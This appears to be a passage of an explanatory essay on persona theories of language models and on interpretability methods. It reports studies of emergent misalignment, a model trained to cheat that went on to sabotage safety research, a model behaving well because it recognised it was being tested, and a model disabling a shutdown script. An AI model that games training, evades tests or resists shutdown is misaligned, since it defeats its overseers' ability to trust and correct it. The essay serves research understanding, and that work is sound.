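If the user had asked for a hole in the code, perhaps to teach a class on computer security, all three programmers would have written one. The program would then be no evidence about the Assistant's character, so the odds would not change. Marks and colleagues compare the unrequested hole to a child learning to bully, and the requested one to a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

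These numbers are invented, and a real network doesn't store a table like this. Training adjusts the network's weights a little at a time, and the Bayesian calculation is only a way to think about the result.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on new examples. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, the examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. Betley's team then asked the model about other subjects. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model, when asked for three philosophical thoughts, answered that AI should enslave humans and rule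 the world. It also suggested a contract killer to a user who was tired of her husband.

The Spanish broadcaster laSexta, in *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, puts the rate of such answers at about 20%, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*. These rates don't describe ordinary conversations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, point out that the original test had only eight questions.

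Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the developers' aims or against human values. The OpenAI follow-up reproduced it with bad advice about health, law, car repair and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

The control experiments are more informative than the main result. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley's team saw no such effect when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user wanted for educational purposes. Anthropic found something similar after it trained a version of Claude to cheat on programming tasks. The model went on to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but these side effects disappeared when the researchers changed the training prompts to ask for the cheating. Developers now use this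 method, which they call inoculation prompting.

### Predictions and explanations after the fact

The idea that language models simulate characters was more than two years old when Betley's team published, so someone who believed it could have predicted the result. The Decoder reports that the team found the effect by chance and was surprised. Before publication, the team asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various possible results, and Evans later said the researchers had rated the actual results as highly surprising.

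Marks has said that emergent misalignment helped persuade him of the persona view, so it can't also be an independent test of that view.

A sceptic can also object that persona theorists could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Many programmers write insecure code because they don't know any better. If careless programmers leave security holes as often as malicious ones do, the probabilities in the table become 66% careless and 33% malicious after two examples, and further examples never change that two-to-one ratio. If careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by a hundred to one, training on insecure code should produce an incompetent programmer with no ill will.

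Marks has replied that the flaws in the training code don't look like ordinary carelessness. Each time, the user supplies an unfinished program and the assistant adds a few lines that contain a flaw for no apparent reason. He also thinks training only has to make malice more common than it was in the original model, which it did. Both points are reasonable, but he made them knowing the result, and nobody had estimated beforehand how strongly such code suggests malice.

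The effect of the training prompt is better evidence for the persona explanation. If bad outputs simply spread from one subject to another, it shouldn't matter whether the user asked for the insecure code, since the code is equally insecure, but it should if training depends on what the code implies about its writer. Betley's team included the educational version to test whether apparent intent mattered, so the persona explanation could have failed.

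Some of their later experiments also look more like predictions. They trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in that century, for example by claiming that the United States has 38 states. Anyone who tried this probably already suspected that training on the bird names would make the model adopt a whole character.

Most of the behavioural evidence that Marks and colleagues give is weaker. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. This claim makes sense if the network borrows from human characters, but nobody predicted it.

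### Tests since February 2026

Some of the newer support comes from studies of networks' internals. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened or weakened single internal features linked to personas. This made a normal model misaligned in up to 62% of its answers, or returned a misaligned one almost to normal. They traced the features to stories about villains and domination in web text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that base models already represent emotions about as clearly as finished assistants do. These results support the claim that characters come from pre-training. The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether asking "what would this character do?" gives good predictions.

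The most direct challenge comes from Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or bad advice, in twelve combinations. They gave the fine-tuned models 822 questions from real chatbot users and had another model score each answer for evilness from 0 to 100. They also measured how far each question lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation, which can be done before fine-tuning. Answers tended to be less evil the further the question was from the training data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly, compared with only −0.07 in the original models.

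That is a specific, numerical prediction, which the persona model has never supplied. The result is a little less impressive than it looks because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the network layer that gave the best result, though the pattern held across many layers.

They also found that format matters. Rewriting the training data in another format with the same content, for example by turning bad medical advice into bad medical software, cut misalignment by about half on average. A character who gives dangerous medical advice seems no nicer for giving it in Python. (One could reply that a wrong line in a program looks more like an accident.)

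Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to act evil. In the instructed models, distance from the insecure-code data had almost no correlation with evilness on average, but the correlation varied widely among the four models. In Olmo, it was −0.66 with the evil instruction, nearly the same as the −0.65 with fine-tuning. In Gemma, it was +0.69 with the instruction. There is also little reason to expect a correlation in models that never trained on the insecure code. The comparison counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches on one general evil character that behaves the same way everywhere, but it doesn't show that no character is involved.

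Li and colleagues measured distance from the questions in the training data, so secure and insecure answers to the same coding questions would lie at the same distance. Yet secure code causes no misalignment. Distance therefore predicts where bad behaviour will spread once training has caused it, but not whether a given set of examples will cause it. The persona rule helps to predict the latter.

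Other experiments also found that the effect depends on context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when a question came with a programming template like those in training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated readily on graded tasks. Elsewhere it was no worse than the regular model and refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers told it that someone would grade its answer.

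Anthropic had found the opposite in its earlier experiment, where cheating on code led to sabotage and talk of world domination. Someone who asked what sort of person cheats at every opportunity would probably have expected Hacker Opus to be generally dishonest.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether misaligned models describe themselves as misaligned. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version which of two descriptions fitted it better, one of a well-behaved AI system and one of a harmful one:

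| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the harmful description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme-sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |

The versions in the first row behave like consistent villains, while the others behave badly but identify as good. As Weckauff and colleagues point out, the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent a persona will be, so it didn't predict this split. The split matters in practice because a developer who checked each version by asking it about itself would have passed three of the six.

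### Mistakes that no character would make

Marks and colleagues discuss behaviour that seems hard to reconcile with their theory. Language models that are good at mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Researchers have also used automated searches to find meaningless strings of text that make an assistant comply with harmful requests.

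Marks and colleagues reply with an example of an author whose character claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right number, or may be sending a coded message. Only the coded message would mean that something other than the character is shaping the dialogue. Marks and colleagues think the assistant's strange mistakes come from the network's limited ability to simulate a knowledgeable character. They compare giving the network a meaningless trigger string to getting the author drunk.

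This may be right, but it could excuse almost any failure. Lakatos's test is whether such a repair predicts anything new, and this one can. If the network lacks the information about which decimal is larger, it should make the same mistake when it writes dialogue for a careful mathematician. If the mathematician gets the answer right and the Assistant gets it wrong, missing information doesn't explain the error. For the trigger strings, Marks and colleagues note that the searches select text that makes the reply begin with agreement, and a character who has agreed to help will normally go on to help. If so, a string should lose most of its effect when researchers force the reply to begin in some neutral way.

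A result from Li and colleagues is harder to explain as character simulation. They added a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight original questions and averaged the evilness of 30 answers to each version. The highest and lowest averages for a single question differed by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. The tokens left the meaning of the question largely unchanged, so they shouldn't make a simulated villain much more or less villainous. Distance from the training data didn't predict these changes either, and Li and colleagues had moderate success only after fitting a more detailed measure.

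### What would count against the theory

Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona would be evidence against their theory. They add that, under the theory, the network can simulate the Assistant badly, drop out of character, or vary the Assistant's personality with the context, and that the theory may not explain everything an assistant does.

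Each qualification is sensible, but together they make the theory compatible with every result so far. A model that behaves badly and calls itself good could be playing a hypocrite. Hacker Opus could be playing someone who cheats in exams and is decent otherwise. The influence of distance could mean that the context brings out different characters. A single observation is therefore unlikely to refute the theory. Researchers could still reject it in favor of a rival if they derived predictions from both in advance and the rival's were more accurate.

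Marks and colleagues supply a good candidate for such a contest. Suppose the bank doesn't want its assistant to reveal the instructions it runs on. The developer could train it to answer "I have no instructions" or to answer "I can't share my instructions". Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie. The persona rule implies that training on the lie will make the assistant more willing to lie about other things, such as fees. A rival rule based on distance from the training data would predict most of the damage in conversations that resemble that data. Researchers could write down both predictions, train both versions and count the false answers about fees. If the two versions were equally honest over many questions, the persona rule would have failed at the kind of prediction it is supposed to make best.

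The example also shows why developers might keep the theory despite its record. Someone who thought only about outputs would see two acceptable ways to keep a secret and might choose the shorter one.

### Shoggoths and operating systems

Even if the Assistant is a character, there may be something else in the network with aims of its own. People who suspect this often draw a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, holding up a smiling mask. The mask is the Assistant, and the monster is the network, which plays along for its own reasons. On the opposite view the network is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program and has no goals at all. Marks and colleagues describe several positions between the two:

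| View | Where the goals are | What to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | In the characters | Training gives the Assistant bad traits |
| Router | In the characters and in a simple mechanism that switches between them | The switching serves an aim that no character has |
| Actor | In a second character who plays the Assistant | The actor bends the performance to suit itself |
| Narrative | In the plot | The Assistant turns bad because the story calls for it |
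| Shoggoth | In the network | The network drops the mask in an unfamiliar situation |

If the operating-system view is right, making an assistant safe mostly means giving it a good character, but on the other views even a thoroughly decent one might not be enough. *are we aligning the model or just its mask* argues more generally that what each safety training technique achieves depends on how much of the model's behaviour the persona explains.

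The router view is the least familiar. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the product deceives its users although neither character is lying, and a safety tool that looks for signs of a lying character might find nothing.

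Marks and colleagues tested finished assistants outside their usual dialogues. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. We might expect a shoggoth with firm goals to pursue them there too, so this result counts somewhat against the strongest version of the shoggoth view.

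In another test, which had a more surprising result, Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user announces a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the assistant will work out a probability with dice, one of the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers. If it lands tails, the assistant will write a program to poison a city's water supply, one of the tasks it least prefers. The message breaks off just before saying how the coin landed, and the network has to continue it. The Assistant isn't supposed to be speaking here, because this is still the user's part of the conversation.

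A network that only predicted text would give heads and tails about equal chances, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues tried 50 variants, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five unwelcome ones and swapping which task went with heads. The finished model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model stayed near 50%.

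Post-training therefore changed more than the Assistant's own lines, which rules out the strictest version of the operating-system view. It doesn't establish that the network has desires. The shoggoth view can explain the change as the network taking on the Assistant's preferences, a looser operating-system view as the Assistant's traits spreading to everything the network writes, and the narrative view as the network learning to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

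Another, more mundane explanation may be that post-training makes text that leads towards poison less likely in any context. "Tails" would then be rare whether or not anything prefers dice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject when it has to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a chat. Repeating the coin flip with two harmless tasks, one the model usually chooses and one it usually avoids, would help separate a preference from a block on dangerous content.

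The balance between these views may also shift. Networks have learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level from random starting weights and without human text, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona. Marks and colleagues expect that developers will usually get persona-like assistants anyway, because reusing a character the network has already learned is easier than building something new. They are less sure that this will last as post-training grows. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that assistants did not become less persona-like during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more doubtful. It grants that developers can fairly easily select for traits such as helpfulness, but calls persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave later.

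### Descriptions that change the thing described

Describing people can change how they behave, whereas Newton's laws had no effect on the planets' orbits. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a sound bank that fails because customers hear a rumour of its failure and withdraw their money, which he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. Something similar can happen with language models, because developers train them on public text, including what people have written about AI.

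Marks and colleagues give an example that probably arose this way. They had Claude Opus 4 continue a thought that began with a warning to itself not to reveal its secret goal, and it gave the goal as "making paperclips". A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and it is very hard to imagine any part of Claude's post-training rewarding such a goal.

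Marks and colleagues cite experimental evidence from a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who changed how often descriptions of AI behaviour appeared in pre-training data. More descriptions of harmful AI led to a more harmful assistant, and more descriptions of well-behaved AI led to a better one. The difference persisted after post-training. The study shows that the loop can work when researchers deliberately add a lot of such text, but not how much the ordinary mixture of news, fiction and research papers affects a commercial model.

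Anthropic wants to use the loop on purpose by writing stories about admirable AI systems and adding them to the training data. These stories could be especially useful for traits that few existing characters have, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory or with being switched off.

The loop makes it harder to compare models of AI by their predictions, because a fair test needs observations that the model didn't influence. If researchers publish many papers that describe assistants as human-like characters, and later assistants train on those papers, the persona model's predictions may succeed partly because of the papers. Similarly, a forecast that assistants will resist being switched off may contribute to that behavior. To measure the influence, a developer could train two networks that differ only in whether their training data includes such papers, then give both the same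 tests.

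## Modelling the inside of a network

Two networks trained on different text may behave differently, but comparing their answers doesn't show what differs inside them. Interpretability researchers try to describe how a network works in terms people can follow. Their descriptions are simplified models, but these researchers have the unusual advantage of having the complete original on their computers. They can run the simplified version beside it and count the disagreements to measure how much accuracy they gave up to make it readable.

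### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to undo this mixing. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary of thousands or even a million. Each feature is a fixed pattern of numbers, and the autoencoder computes how strongly to include it. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts in which it is strongest. If these all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers label the feature "Golden Gate Bridge".

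Nobody gives the autoencoder a list of concepts. Its training adjusts the dictionary and the strengths to reduce

loss = reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the real activation and the rebuilt one, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features for every activation, and the result would be no easier to read than the original.

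Suppose an activation contains "bank" at strength 3 and "complaint" at strength 1, and the dictionary already has a separate feature of standard size for each. The autoencoder chooses strengths a and b to minimise (3 − a)² + (1 − b)² + λ(a + b). The best choice is to reduce each strength by λ/2, stopping at zero:

| λ | "Bank" | "Complaint" | Active features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
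| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

As the penalty rises, the description gets shorter and the error grows. At λ = 2 the researcher has only one feature to read, but she no longer knows that the customer was complaining.

The penalty also makes "bank" look weaker than it is. A fixed penalty of 2 for each active feature would avoid this. The autoencoder would keep "bank" at its full strength of 3 and drop "complaint", with an error of 1 instead of 2. But the number of active features changes in jumps, and training needs a quantity that changes gradually. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues avoided the problem by separating the choice of features from the estimate of their strengths.

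This penalty, unlike the 2k in Akaike's formula, is there to make the description easier to read, and no formula determines how much accuracy is worth giving up for that.

A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the concepts the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

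### Putting the model in the network's place

Features describe what a network represents at one point in its calculation. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that a researcher thinks produces a particular behaviour. To score the circuit, she switches off everything else, runs the circuit on a set of inputs, and counts how often its output matches the full network's. If they match on 94 of 100 inputs, the circuit error is 6%.

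The score depends on how she switches off the units outside the circuit. She can set them to zero or hold each at its average value. If she averages only over prompts for the same task, the average may still carry information those prompts share, such as that the next word is a name, and the circuit then gets help from units it was supposed to work without. Averaging over ordinary text makes the test harder.

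A circuit's score also depends on what counts as a match with the full model. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the full model's top-ranked next tokens. A circuit could therefore score well on predicting the model's most likely next token but badly on predicting the probabilities of all tokens.

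Researchers can also build a substitute for part of the network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a system of sparse features to imitate a network's MLPs, the blocks that do much of the processing within each layer, and then replaced the MLPs with it. When they tested this on an 18-layer language model, the version with their largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of the test prompts.

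That figure is hard to compare with an ordinary accuracy score. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the replacement would probably do better on everyday text, where many words are easy to guess. But the test also kept the original's attention layers, which move information between tokens, and this made the replacement's task easier. Small errors also build up from layer to layer. If each of 17 layers independently had a 4% chance of spoiling the answer, the answer would survive only about half the time.

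To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added back the difference between the original model and the imitation at each step, and froze the attention patterns. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the correction guarantees it. They point out that the two models could still reach that output in different ways.

They therefore tested the mechanism by intervening on it. One of their prompts introduces "The National Digital Analytics Group" and begins its acronym with N, and the model completes it with "DAG". Their diagram shows three main paths, which run from each of the last three words through features that promote that word's first letter. If the diagram is right, suppressing the features for "Digital" should make the model less likely to include the D. Across their prompts, such interventions mostly had the kind of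 effect the diagrams implied. The word "National" has almost no influence in the diagram, probably because it acts through the attention patterns, which the method doesn't explain.

A complete diagram can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten, which reduced the share of behaviour explained by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remained, so a person still had to group them and decide which ones to follow.

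### Testing whether the features are useful

If an autoencoder has found a network's real concepts, its features should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the features on probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* A probe is a simple classifier that uses a network's activations to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence mentions a living room.

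Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that used autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They expected the features to help most when there were few examples, one answer was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test examples differed from the training ones, because a short list of real concepts should leave a probe less room to fit chance patterns in the sample.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. With plenty of good data, adding the autoencoder probes to her toolkit changed her choice on 14 of the 113 datasets and made her average result slightly worse. The probes gave no overall advantage with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data either. When the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because the researchers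 had translated them, the probes often did worse than a plain statistical classifier.

The probes also classified better with autoencoders that used more features at a time, so making the features sparse enough to interpret made classification worse.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 on a safety task, detecting requests for harmful help. Some of their prompts hid a harmful request behind a trick, and others contained harmful text with an innocent instruction, such as to count its words. They tested the probes on tricks and instructions that had not appeared in training. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect. A probe with a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples, and one with about twenty fitted them but did clearly worse on the new tricks.

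An ordinary probe trained on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones also did worse on the new tricks, so the autoencoder had apparently lost information about harmful intent. Average reconstruction error can't reveal this because it doesn't distinguish between losing trivial information and losing the information the user needs.

These results are weaker evidence against Hausman's view than they seem. He thought that looking under a car's hood helps most when conditions change, but a mechanic who does this inspects the engine that drives the car. An autoencoder is a separate model built to resemble the network, so inspecting it helps only to the extent that the two are alike.

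The features did help Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless prompts came from sources with different formatting, so a probe could tell them apart by details such as a closing bracket. The team might have found this by simpler means, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with similar problems. Still, researchers can notice things in a list of readable features that they wouldn't have thought to train a classifier to detect.

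### The pragmatic turn and its critics

Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority, and by the end of 2025 their team had changed its whole approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team gives up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and proposes to measure progress by proxy tasks, which are tasks on current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. The team regrets spending much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error, because nobody knew how low the error had to be or what an improvement would make possible.

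Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activity connected with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. They had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the network, and sparse autoencoders didn't produce a better method.

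In some cases, the team could explain a model's behaviour without looking inside the network. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Someone who treats the model as an agent might suspect a drive for self-preservation, but it always complied when the prompt stated that shutdown came first.

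Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares outside tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead a programmer for a long time. A proper debugger shows her at once which of her assumptions were wrong. He also argues, much as Hausman does, that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

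Gao thinks there are useful ways to measure progress towards full understanding too. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, the team used new models that it had trained to have few connections, and it has not yet shown that the method works on existing models. Gao also says every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he knows.

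A reader of Gao's essay objected that no person could hold every detail of a large AI system in her head. Answering even one question with certainty would be just as hard, because she would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. Lillicrap and Kording's comparison with Go supports this objection. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by contrast, argues that if interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a network's insides, the work that survives will be whatever performs best, whether or not it helps anyone understand more.

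The pragmatic team has the better evidence on problems that researchers can already observe. Its case is weaker for future systems, because proxy tasks test methods only on current models. The team admits that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark of obvious lies and still miss a strategic one. It argues that ambitious work should also face practical tests, not that it should stop.

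### Many circuits for one behaviour

A researcher who wants full understanding also needs to know when she has found the right explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a perfect score is enough to show that an explanation is right. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. The network in their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

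There are several ways to calculate XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 alone or the second is 1 alone. The answers are always the same, but the intermediate steps differ:

| Inputs | At least one | Both | First alone | Second alone | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| 1, 0 | yes | no | yes | no | 1 |
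| 0, 1 | yes | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 1, 1 | yes | yes | no | no | 0 |

Looking at the neurons may not show which steps the network takes, because a neuron's activity is a number and the researcher has to choose which values count as "yes". Suppose a neuron has activity 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron detects "at least one" if the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "yes", but "both" if she sets the threshold at 1.5.

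In a network with six hidden neurons, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations consistent with its neurons' activity, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of the network. They then started with two candidate methods of calculating XOR and looked for places in the network that matched. They tested each match by changing the activity there and checking whether the output changed as the method implied. Both methods passed this test perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

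As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, but it stopped falling beyond about four functions.

A language model learns far more than four functions, so its explanations may be more tightly constrained. Nobody has shown that they are, and researchers can't list every circuit in a network as large as a language model. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which is larger than the four-function network. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

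Fidelity alone is therefore not enough to choose one explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but give the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

It does matter to someone who plans to change the network. Suppose the bank's developer finds a circuit that fully accounts for the assistant's tendency to reveal account details, and removes it. If a second circuit can do the same job, the tendency may remain. Researchers have seen something like this in language models, called self-repair, where other parts compensate for one that has been disabled. Following Levins's advice, a conclusion that holds for every circuit the developer can find is safer than one that depends on a particular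 circuit.

### A global workspace in Claude

Most of these methods start with the network's parts and work upwards, but a study published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026 started with a theory of the human brain. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a small shared workspace that many processes can read.

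Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether a language model has anything that plays the role of a global workspace. They began with one property of the workspace, that people can put its contents into words. For every token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They averaged across a thousand prompts to find patterns connected with the token in general, not just in one sentence. This method, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens. The J-space is the activity that a few of these patterns can account for.

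They then tested the J-space for the other properties of a workspace. The examples below come from their paper and from Anthropic's summary of it:

| Property in people | Observation in Claude |
|---|---|
| We can hold a thought in mind on purpose | Told to count to five and "introspect deeply", it counted while words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked high in the J-space |
| We reason with it step by step | Without the J-space, it struggled with complex reasoning |
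| We can use the same thought for many purposes | Once "France" was active, the model could go on to its capital, currency or continent |
| Most processing does without it | Without the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts |

These results are stronger evidence because the researchers had selected the patterns only for their connection with words. The patterns could easily have failed the other tests, for instance by affecting what the model says but not how it reasons.

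The theory also suggested an experiment that few people would otherwise have tried. If a model reasons with the same patterns it uses for speech, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model also behaved better when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained it to do so. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing the patterns for those words undid most of the improvement.

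This is a success by Lakatos's standard, because the workspace theory predicted something new and the prediction came true. The result also supports the persona selection model, which implies that a model that learns to voice ethical principles will act more like someone who holds them. Removing the patterns distinguishes the two ideas a little better, since only the workspace theory predicts where in the network the change should be.

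The lens finds only concepts that fit into a single token unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the limit on how many patterns can count towards the J-space at once is also somewhat arbitrary. In Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside writer reproduced a small example on an open model, which is helpful but far short of repeating the main experiments.

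Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, replied in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They say they wrote it over several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They are therefore not entirely independent reviewers. But their involvement also suggests that the borrowed concept was useful, because it let neuroscientists ask specific questions about a language model.

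Gurnee and colleagues use the word "conscious" in their title, but they claim only that some information in the model is available for report and reasoning. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything, and the Hugging Face article also concludes that the study doesn't settle that question.

The comparison with the brain is also incomplete in other ways. The brain's workspace sends information back to the specialised processes through loops, while the broadcasting in Claude happens during a single pass through the layers. According to the theory, a thought also enters the human workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing "ignition". Gurnee and colleagues saw some competition for places in the J-space but couldn't tell whether it was equally abrupt. Researchers could test this by making a hint in the prompt gradually clearer and recording whether the concept's strength in the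 J-space rises steadily or jumps.

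## How an analogy carries conclusions to a machine

Gurnee and colleagues took a theory of the human brain and checked, one property at a time, whether it also described a language model. People who compare AI with something familiar, such as a new employee, an alien or a parrot, usually skip this checking and tend to accept whatever conclusions come with the comparison. Philosophers and psychologists have studied when accepting such conclusions is reasonable.

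### Hesse's three lists

Every analogy compares its target with a more familiar source. In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of the two into three lists, using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy contains the known similarities, and the negative analogy contains the known differences. The neutral analogy contains the features of the source that the target may or may not have.

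When Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude with the brain, the ability to put thoughts into words was part of the positive analogy, and the brain's feedback loops were part of the negative analogy. Sudden "ignition" is still part of the neutral analogy because they couldn't tell whether Claude has it.

New conclusions come from the neutral list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and smell. He knew that pointed metal attracts laboratory electricity, but nobody knew whether it attracts lightning, so he proposed an experiment.

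Similarities don't always support a conclusion. Two swans can have the same colour and two lines can have the same length, and both relations obey the same logic: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. But the fact that white swans gather in flocks is no reason to expect anything similar of lines of equal length.

Hesse therefore added two conditions. The shared features must be causally related to the conclusion in the source, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that relation. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid, but Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. According to the encyclopedia, both conditions are too strict. Franklin's argument was good even though he knew of no cause connecting his twelve features with the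 attraction to metal.

### Relations and surface features

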